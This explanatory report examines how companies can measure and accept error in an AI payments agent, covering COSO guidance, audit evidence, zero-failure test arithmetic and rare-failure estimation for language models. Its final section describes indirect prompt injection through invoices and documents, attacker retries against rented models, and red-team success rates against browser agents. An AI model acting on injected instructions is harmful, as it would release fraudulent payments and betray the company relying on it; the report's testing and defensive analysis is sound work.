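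## The middle position: accepted within set limits

A company that needs its agent's judgement can still limit how much it relies on that judgement. COSO takes this approach in its guidance on generative AI, written by Emett and four co-authors and released on 23 February 2026. The guidance allows a company to use a fallible model within its controls if the company decides how much error it will accept, checks the output and keeps watching for changes.

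The guidance applies COSO's 2013 framework, unchanged, to eight uses of generative AI. These include extracting data, processing transactions and running tasks with several steps, all of which the payments agent does.

### Outputs as claims

Emett wants companies to treat outputs as claims, so a company whose agent reports that an invoice matches a delivery record should be able to check the record before relying on the answer. How much checking the answer needs depends on how much damage an error could do, how fast the damage would spread and how hard the error would be to notice.

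Generative AI can do some of the checking, with one model cross-checking another or scanning a company's records for anomalies. But these models need monitoring too. In one of Emett's examples, a company used AI to find duplicate suppliers in its records, and the system missed duplicates when new suppliers' records used a local currency format. The company fixed this by first converting all the currency fields to a common format.

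Emett tells companies that use AI to look for anomalies to "calibrate acceptable false positive/negative rates". If the payments agent does this checking, a false negative is a bad request that it pays, and a false positive is a good request that it refuses. If it misses 5% of the 400 bad requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the 199,600 good ones, it refuses 380 bad requests and 1,996 good ones. Staff who review its refusals would then clear about five good requests for every bad one they confirm.

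Suppose the company made the agent stricter, cutting the misses to 2% but raising the wrongful refusals to 4%. The agent would stop 12 more bad requests and hold up 5,988 more good ones, about 500 for each extra bad request stopped. If each good request takes five minutes to clear, those 500 would take about 42 hours of work, which is worth it to stop a $50,000 fraud but not a $500 one. Emett's list of AI monitoring risks also includes "alert fatigue", in which staff see so many alarms that they miss real incidents.

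### From pass or fail to tolerance ranges

Looking ahead, Emett suggests that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" because generative AI is probabilistic. Companies would rely less on a single pass-or-fail measure and would set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, cybersecurity, how well the system's answers can be explained and how quickly the model changes.

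Auditors already accept something similar, since a tolerable deviation rate is a tolerance range for one measure. The guidance doesn't cover how to combine several measures. If a company averages its scores, good accuracy could hide a serious data leak. If it requires every measure to stay in range, it will get false alarms. For example, if it tracks six independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of going out of range in a month when nothing is wrong, at least one will do so in about 26% of such months.

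A range also applies to performance over a period, so the agent can make one very costly payment in a month when its failure rate is within the range.

Some measures are much harder to collect than others. Emett gives the example of a model that monitors expense claims. The company retrains it if its monthly precision (the share of flagged claims that really are problems) or recall (another name for sensitivity) falls below a set level. The new version then has to run alongside the old one, and the control's owner and the reviewers must both approve it. The company can calculate precision by investigating the flagged claims, but to calculate recall it also has to find problems that the model missed. It would need something like the banks' sampling below their alert thresholds.

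### When a company relies on AI

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Under Emett's definition, management relies on an AI system when the system's output is part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's results, the company relies on the AI. Emett says the company does not rely on the AI if the manager repeats the matching, for all the items or a sample, and documents the review.

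A company that relies on AI has to meet the normal standard of evidence for financial-reporting controls. It should record the model's version, configuration and prompt (the instructions it received), explain how it chose any sample, resolve exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. An auditor who questions a June decision the following February can then find out which version made it. A company that doesn't rely on the AI may be able to keep proportionately less evidence.

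This definition is weak in how it treats samples. If the AI makes 200,000 matches and the manager repeats 60 of them, the company still depends on the AI for the other 199,940. The 60 may be good evidence of how often the AI is wrong, but "reliance backed by a test" would be a more accurate name for this arrangement.

Auditors are nevertheless starting to use the distinction. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the accounting firm's advice on IT audits, cites it as a key factor in deciding which controls are relevant. Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026) reports that the AICPA has also told auditors to find out early how far a company's financial reporting relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business.

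Whether the company relies on the payments agent depends on the objective. If the payee gate blocks unapproved payees anyway, the company isn't relying on the agent to keep them out. But if a manager releases invoices from approved suppliers because the agent found nothing wrong with them, the company is relying on the agent to check those invoices.

### An agent that posts its own entries

Emett's example of automatic posting shows how the limits could work. An AI agent reconciles accounts by matching corresponding items in two sets of records. It gives each match a confidence score and posts the entry by itself only if the score is above a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide.

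The company could validate the threshold on past matches whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it tries 10,000 of them.

| Confidence score | Matches | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 90 to 94 | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| Below 90 | 800 | 160 | 20% |

With a threshold of 95, the agent would post 80% of the matches and get one in 500 wrong. If a manager lowered the threshold to 90 to save time, one in 20 of the newly automated entries would be wrong. The overall figure would not show this, because the error rate for all posted entries would still be only 0.8%.

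Emett calls this danger "threshold creep". In the example, several people have to approve any change to the threshold. The company also logs the evidence, samples entries afterwards and watches for changes in the model's behaviour. After this change, the sample should come mainly from entries scoring between 90 and 94, where the new errors would be.

Reviewers who see only the low-scoring items will never see an error that the agent made with high confidence, so the company should also follow Emett's advice to repeat some reconciliations by hand and track how often staff reverse an entry. The example is still an easier case than paying suppliers, because an accountant can correct a wrong entry at the end of the month.

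### Five ways to validate the output

Emett lists five approaches that companies can combine, depending on the risk, the control's objective, the system's complexity and the other controls in place.

**Human review** can mean repeating all of the AI's work or sampling only the exceptions. If staff review only the requests the payments agent refuses, they will learn how many good payments it holds up, but nothing about the bad ones it releases.

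**Performance testing** runs the system on cases with known answers, including unusual ones. It is the most direct way to measure the failure rate on demand, provided the test cases resemble the real ones. Emett describes a legal team that used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes, so testing only on clean PDFs would have overstated the system's accuracy.

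**Multi-model validation** compares the system's output with that of other AI models or ordinary software. If two models disagree about whether an invoice is genuine, at least one is wrong, and a person can investigate. Models that agree may both be wrong, especially if they share the same weaknesses. Comparison with ordinary software is more conclusive, but only for tasks that someone can reduce to rules.

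**Data analytics monitoring** checks the output for anomalies and gradual changes. If the agent usually refuses 1.2% of requests and the figure falls to 0.6% the week after a model update, something has probably changed. The company would still have to find out whether the agent had become more lenient or fewer bad requests had arrived. If an agent had missed 40% of false invoices from its first day, the monitoring might show no change.

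**Third-party validation** is review or certification by an independent outsider, who has less reason to overlook problems. It can be particularly useful when the company buys its AI from a supplier that discloses little, but the supplier's certificate may not cover the company's own instructions, documents and suppliers.

### How KPMG and Deloitte read the guidance

Two of the largest audit firms agree that COSO's generative AI guidance adds no binding rules. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes the guidance from a formally issued framework and calls reliance on AI an "emerging topic". Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes it as most effective when used as an extension of the 2013 framework, rather than as "a prescriptive rulebook".

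Deloitte focuses more on how the technology changes the work. It argues that auditors and management have to move from rule-based systems to models with variable outcomes, and from point-in-time checks to continuous monitoring. It also advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. This is sensible because COSO has set no standard amount, and a company could otherwise learn at year-end that it had kept the wrong records.

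KPMG is more concerned with whether the parts together form a working control. It warns that a company can assess each use of AI separately and still miss an error in how information passes between uses. The measurements also need validation, because a dashboard that reports 98% accuracy is evidence only if someone has checked how the system calculates the figure.

KPMG also asks companies to consider whether any problem that led them to improve their AI was a control deficiency. In one of Emett's cases, an accounting team used AI to record expenses before the invoices arrived, based on past billing. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly invoices, the AI stopped recording the monthly expense. A month-end review caught the omission, and the team added alerts and a regular review by the controller. By KPMG's reasoning, the team should also have asked whether its financial-reporting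 controls had been deficient before these changes. A company could avoid that question by treating every retraining as routine maintenance.

Most companies may not be ready for any of this. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner of Deloitte, cites figures showing that 25% of organisations report a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Deloitte sells services in both areas.

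### What a SOC 2 report shows about AI

A company that rents its payments agent may have to rely on the vendor's SOC 2 report. The AICPA's criteria for these reports set no minimum accuracy for AI. The most relevant category is processing integrity, under which the auditor judges whether the system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's objectives.

The outcome of an audit therefore depends heavily on what the vendor has promised customers. An auditor can test a claim that the agent stops at least 95% of payments to unapproved payees, but a promise of only "AI-assisted screening" includes no figure to test. Two vendors could both receive clean reports even though one vendor's agent misses 5% of bad requests and the other's misses 30%.

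Auditors must also decide what evidence to ask for. One might test the agent on bad requests, while another might check only that the vendor monitors the model and investigates errors. The accounting firm Baker Tilly suggests controls such as logging and correcting errors in a model's output and continuously assessing its accuracy. A vendor could do all of these and still have an inaccurate model. A customer should read the auditor's description of the tests, and ask the vendor for the failure rate if the report doesn't give one.

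The AICPA is revising the criteria, and in October 2026 it published a draft with new "points of focus" on AI (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). They cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. These topics don't include a numerical standard for accuracy. Points of focus are aids to judgement, and a vendor doesn't have to satisfy each one to meet a criterion.

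The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors could adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to how vendors describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a separate certification for AI systems and agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of these systems' business risks.

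### Who sets the tolerance

COSO's approach has a gap, because Emett gives no figures for acceptable error and leaves management to choose them. A company could measure its agent, find that it misses 12% of bad requests, and then set the tolerance at 15%. The agent would pass, but the test would show only that it was no worse than before.

Other rule-makers have limited companies' freedom to set their own error tolerances. The Basel Committee fixes the expected error rate for banks' trading models, and the draft European rules for medicines factories require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. COSO's guidance covers everything from marketing summaries to insurance claims, so a single error limit would make little sense. But COSO could have required companies to set their tolerances before testing and to justify them by the harm that errors would cause.

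A company can work out a tolerable failure rate from the loss it will accept. Suppose its agent receives 400 payment requests a year that it should refuse, averaging $8,000 each, and the company is willing to lose $80,000 a year to them. It can then tolerate ten wrong payments, a failure rate of 2.5%. An agent that missed 5% would cost it about $160,000, twice the limit. Because the calculation uses an average, the company also needs a gate that caps the size of each payment. Without one, a single $10 million mistake would cost 125 times the annual limit.

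An outside auditor provides another check on controls over financial reporting. The auditor isn't bound by management's tolerance and still has to decide under the PCAOB's rules whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. Nobody has to make that judgement about an internal tool that affects only customers or operations.

### Human reviewers miss errors too

COSO's approach often depends on a person to catch the model's errors. Emett recognises that people can trust AI too readily (automation bias), but doesn't estimate how often this causes them to miss an error.

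Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale and showed them a suggested grade for each, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
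|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These percentages don't apply directly to invoices, because grading an X-ray is a different skill and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But they show that a qualified person's approval can be weak evidence that the AI was right.

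Reviewing payments could be harder in one respect, because bad payments would be rarer and it would be difficult to stay alert for them. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, whereas an agent that misses 20 bad requests among 200,000 a year releases about one bad payment in 10,000. Over 250 working days, a single reviewer would have to check about 800 requests a day, or one every 36 seconds in an eight-hour day, and would come across a bad one about every two and a half weeks.

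The company would also struggle to tell whether the reviewer was paying attention. Deloitte suggests tracking how often people override the AI, but a reviewer might override almost nothing either because the agent performs very well or because they are approving everything without looking.

A better test is to mix known bad invoices in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops, much as drug makers test their inspectors with defective containers. At least some of the test invoices should be ones the agent has wrongly approved, because an invoice that fools the agent may fool the reviewer too. The company could also have reviewers judge some invoices before they see the agent's answer, so that the answer can't influence them.

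## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough

A company can test its payments agent as it might test a human reviewer, by planting invoices it knows are bad and counting how many the agent pays. If the agent refuses them all, the company has some evidence that failures are rare. More tests make that evidence stronger, and the first disagreement between supporters and opponents of probabilistic controls is over how many are enough. Fifty-nine tests without a failure may satisfy an auditor, but someone worried about a $10 million payment could reasonably ask for thousands.

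### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of bad requests, and test results are independent. The agent then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row but less than a 5% chance of passing 59.

To rule out a failure rate of p or more with confidence C, the tester needs enough tests to make a clean result unlikely at that rate:

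(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 95% | about 3 million |

The first two rows match the smallest and largest samples that Christensen and colleagues calculated from the audit firms' policies. Ruling out a low failure rate p with 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ p tests, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

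The 95% means that an agent that fails 5% of the time would get a clean result in fewer than one in 20 runs of the test. It is not the chance that this agent fails less often than that, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

A single failure raises the cost. The tester then has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

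Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 tests if none fail, 93 if one fails and 124 if two fail. The same calculation settles a case that the PCAOB left to judgement, one deviation in a sample of 60. If the true rate were 5%, a sample that size would contain at most one deviation 19% of the time, well above the 5% to 10% risk that the PCAOB suggests.

Running 93 tests and allowing one failure can be worth the extra work because a good agent is more likely to pass. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 76% chance of meeting that standard, compared with a 55% chance of completing 59 tests without a failure.

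### Why the bad requests have to be planted

Like the auditor's sample of 60, a random sample of 59 of the year's 200,000 requests would rarely include any of the 400 that the agent should refuse. On average it would include 59 × 400 ÷ 200,000 = 0.12 of them, so an agent that paid every request would pass the test 89% of the time.

A clean sample of 59 requests still shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of all requests lead to a wrong payment. But an agent that never refused anything would make wrong payments on only 0.2% of requests, so the result is almost no evidence that the agent refuses bad requests. A random sample would need 29,500 requests to include 59 bad ones on average.

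The PCAOB's sampling standard warns of a similar mistake in testing the accounts. An auditor looking for purchases missing from the books can't find them by sampling recorded purchases, and has to sample from a source that includes the missing ones. Likewise, a tester looking for refusals the agent failed to make has to sample from a set of bad requests.

Engineers already measure emergency equipment by its "probability of failure on demand", the chance that it fails when needed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommended this measure for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Years of normal operation provide little evidence about whether the shutdown would work.

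If the agent refuses all 59 planted requests, the company can rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate on demand of 5% or more, which would mean at least 20 bad payments in an average year. If it refuses all 299 in a longer test, the company can rule out a rate of 1% or more, which would mean at least four.

When the objective is to pay only approved payees, the company can use ordinary software to compare all 200,000 past requests with the approved list and count how many of the 400 bad ones the agent paid. That doesn't work for false invoices from approved suppliers, so the company has to plant examples of those.

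The planted requests also need to be as difficult as the real ones. Suppose 300 of the year's 400 bad requests are crude and 100 are skilful, and the agent refuses every crude one but pays 20% of the skilful ones. It makes 20 bad payments a year, a failure rate of 5%. If the company had tested it with 299 crude requests, it would have concluded that the rate was below 1%. The company could avoid this mistake by testing each kind separately, but would then need a full set of tests for each.

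### Setting the tolerable rate from the harm

An auditor's customary 5% takes no account of how many bad requests this company receives or what each mistake costs. The earlier calculation, which gave 2.5% for a company willing to lose $80,000 a year, includes both:

tolerable rate = acceptable yearly loss ÷ (bad requests per year × average loss per failure)

The table keeps the $80,000 limit and varies the rest.

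| Bad requests per year | Average loss per failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean tests at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $500 | 40% | 6 |
| 400 | $8,000 | 2.5% | 119 |
| 4,000 | $8,000 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 400 | $200,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Fifty-nine tests are more than the company needs in the first row and far too few in the last. In the third row, the business has become ten times larger but its owners still won't accept a loss of more than $80,000, so the company needs about ten times as much evidence about the same agent.

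These rates keep losses within the limit only on average. At a 2.5% failure rate, the company would average ten bad payments a year, but it would have more than ten in about 40% of years. To be 95% sure of no more than ten in a given year, it would need a failure rate of about 1.5%, and roughly 200 tests with no failures to support that rate.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, also bases the amount of testing on how bad a mistake would be. (Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.) Kaur compares two possible failure rates for a model, p and half of p. Each clean test makes the lower rate a little more likely. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates start out equally likely, the tests have to reduce the odds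 of the higher rate to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean tests when p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. These numbers are higher than those in the first table because the evidence has to be stronger and has to distinguish a failure rate from one half as high.

Kaur uses this to judge public safety tests for language models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Passing them all still rules out failure rates above 0.57%, which is useful when the harm is common or mild. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless, and asks developers to state the upper limit their tests place on the failure rate instead of reporting that they saw no failures. Few developers disclose enough for a reader to calculate that limit. In nine public documents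 from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests.

### What counts as one test

The formula assumes independent tests, and it is easy to count too many. Suppose the company's staff write 30 false invoices and make ten versions of each by changing the names and amounts. The agent refuses all 300, which seems to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But an agent that spots one version will probably spot the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the "design effect":

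design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of versions in each group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for independent tests to 1 for versions that always succeed or fail together. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 tests are equivalent to about 158 independent tests and rule out only failure rates above about 1.9%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 30 and rule out only rates above 9.5%. Kaur warns that the zero-failure formula is only approximate when used with the corrected number, but a rough correction is better than none.

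Running the same request several times raises a similar problem. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, took five answers to each, and counted four prompts as having produced a harmful answer. That puts the share of vulnerable prompts between about 0.3% and 3.1%, at 95% confidence. The share of harmful answers, which is what matters to users, can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were harmful.

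Repeated runs still help when output varies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that a single answer agreed with the majority only 92.5% of the time. Three answers raised the agreement to 95%, and the paper recommends at least three per prompt. However, the majority answer is a poor standard for payments, because an agent that refuses 19 times out of 20 to pay an invoice it should refuse has the right majority answer but would still pay one such invoice in 20.

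A clean result also means little if an unsafe model would pass the same tests. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here means running the tests on a model known to be unsafe. Suppose a team of testers can get a bad payment out of 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If the team can't get one out of the company's agent, the odds that the agent is safe rise ninefold. If the team could get a bad payment out of 85% of safe agents instead of 10%, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. The team's whole effort counts as one trial, even if it sends the agent a hundred invoices, because each invoice builds on what the team learned from the last.

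### Software too reliable to test

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of this approach decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cited a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion should conclude after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

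t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, it would already need to have run for a billion without one. By the same reasoning, an agent that has refused 299 planted requests has about a 43% chance of handling a year's 400 real ones without a mistake.

An observer who has good reasons for confidence before testing can conclude more. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, and will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe in those odds before testing starts. A good development process might justify some of that belief, but they found little evidence about how often such processes succeed.

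Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached by the 40th failure, and 70 times the average reached by the 130th. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing each one helps less.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

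They also described an exception for systems that receive few demands in real use but can answer test demands very quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. The payments agent fits this exception because it receives only 400 bad requests a year and could answer a planted one in seconds. At five seconds each, with 100 running at a time, three million tests would take less than two days.

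Writing the tests and marking the answers is the hard part. Software can generate requests for payment to unapproved payees and check the results, but a rule-based gate already blocks those. A convincing false invoice might take someone ten minutes to write. At that pace, 2,995 would take about 500 hours, and three million half a million hours. A company could ask a language model to write them, but would then have to show that they were as varied and persuasive as real fraud.

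Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about conventional software when they revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that cheaper computing had made very large simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of marking the answers could be trusted. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never set one, and thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system.

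### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Designers choose a level according to how much the system has to reduce risk, and the level sets the required failure rate. For systems called on to act no more than once a year, each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates per demand. The last column below applies the zero-failure formula to the highest rate in each range.

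| Level | Average failure rate on demand | Clean tests to rule out a higher rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An agent that misses 5% of bad requests would fall in the weakest band, and 59 clean tests could not place it higher. But this table doesn't apply to systems that face more than one demand a year, as the agent does. For those, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An agent that fails on 1% of 400 demands a year fails four times a year. The standard covers physical safety, so a company doesn't have to apply it to payments, but the two scales illustrate why the tolerable failure rate per demand has to fall as demands become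 more frequent.

For software, the standard also recommends development and testing practices that become stricter at each level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still didn't agree on what following a level's practices proved about the finished system. A developer could therefore follow the SIL 4 practices without having evidence of a SIL 4 failure rate.

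### Estimating failures too rare to count

Makers of sterile products can justify claiming a one-in-a-million failure rate without three million tests because they know how the survival of microbes changes with the dose. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software usually has no equivalent of the dose because it fails on particular combinations of events. Engineers therefore can't test it under greater stress and calculate how often it would fail in normal use. Researchers have recently looked for an equivalent for language models. This matters in practice because, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, failures that are almost impossible to see in testing will occur with some regularity once the public is using a model.

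One approach measures how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even for queries the model usually refused. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a line for how the highest values grow with the number of queries, then extended the line to larger numbers of queries. An auditor could do the same with planted invoices. Two agents might each refuse all 59, even if one came close to paying several.

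Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation but imprecise for a control. If a forecast of four bad payments a year had the same margin of error, the true number could be 40. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Because it relies on only ten values, a different test set can change the forecast.

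Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come closer to specifying how much testing is needed. In their main example, they further trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after the training, so direct testing could not show whether the training had helped.

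The training had changed the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. The researchers reversed that change, then kept going in the same direction until failures became common. At 5.5 times the size of the original change, 124 of 1,024 runs failed, or about 12%. The probabilities recorded in those failed runs also show how fast the failure rate is changing at that point. If s is the slope and d the distance back to the trained model, the estimate is:

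failure rate = amplified failure rate × e^(−s × d)

With a slope of 1.5, for example, the estimate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about three failures in 100,000 runs. With a slope of 1.3, it would be about three times higher, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate greatly. The method also assumes that the slope stays roughly constant throughout the extrapolation.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against large direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Each estimate used about 1,000 runs that a person or program had to mark, plus a scan of unmarked runs, which takes less work, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. The largest underestimate was 12% of the measured rate, and the largest overestimate was five times the measured rate. These are good results, but only for one small model writing short pieces of code from fixed prompts. The estimates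 measure how often a model fails on a given prompt, so they don't replace testing on a varied set of invoices. The method also needs the model's full probabilities at two stages of training, which a company that rents its agent is unlikely to have.

Other methods estimate the rate without assuming a constant slope. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights the results. If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular bad answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This works badly when the original model fails in ways that the less safe version rarely does. In Reichherzer and colleagues' comparison, some such estimates were too low by a factor of more than 50. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu,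 Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, can prove a lower limit on the chance that a model responds harmfully to a prompt. A model gives every possible response a probability, so they search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower limit because any harmful responses the search missed would only add to it. A high enough total could prove that an agent is too risky, but an auditor deciding whether to rely on the agent needs an upper limit, and the missed responses could add any amount.

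Underestimating a failure rate is also more dangerous to an auditor than overestimating it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The least biased method generally did best when they penalised both kinds of error about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. A company testing an agent that can release $10 million would have good reason to choose a method that tends to overestimate, even though it might then reject an agent that was safe enough.

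## Whether failures are random, chosen by an attacker or shared

A failure rate measured in testing predicts losses only if later requests resemble the tested ones and the failures are independent of one another. An opponent of probabilistic controls can accept a measured rate of 5% and still reject those assumptions. A fraudster can keep submitting invoices until one gets through, a second safeguard may miss the same invoices as the first, and every copy of a model may make the same mistake at the same time.

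### An attacker can try again

If each attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need an agent that fails on no more than about one attempt in 2,000.

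Limiting the attempts may be easier. A thief has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, but could try all 10,000 combinations if the bank didn't block the card after a few wrong guesses. The company could suspend a supplier after three refused invoices, which at 1% per attempt would limit the fraudster's chance of getting one accepted to about 3%. This wouldn't stop someone who registers again under another name. And if the company rents a widely available model, a fraudster can practise on another copy and send only an invoice that worked, so the company would see one attempt instead of a hundred.

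The best public figures on determined attackers concern indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a large public competition in such attacks. They note that agents are exposed when they process outside data such as emails and documents. The payments agent is exposed in this way because it reads invoices from strangers all day.

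Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model, includes results for agents that operate a web browser. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. They had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer ones. In every scenario the model was certain to encounter the attack, and software checked whether the attack had worked.

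| Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Scenarios expected if attempts were independent | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 51 | 1 |

The safeguards are detectors that look for injected instructions and a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic always runs the detectors in this product and turned them off only to test the models alone.

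The successes clustered in ten scenarios. If attempts had been independent, the 2.64% success rate for Fable 5.1 would have led to a breach in about 26. That rate also covers more than one model, because sessions with Fable 5.1 sometimes hand a request to another. About 11% of attempts went to Claude Opus 4.8 in this way, and they produced 20 of the 29 successes. About one in six of these attempts succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself.

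Clustering also weakens the evidence from tests in which no attack succeeded. With safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, which puts the upper limit on breaches at about 2.7% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent tests would wrongly lower that limit to 0.27%.

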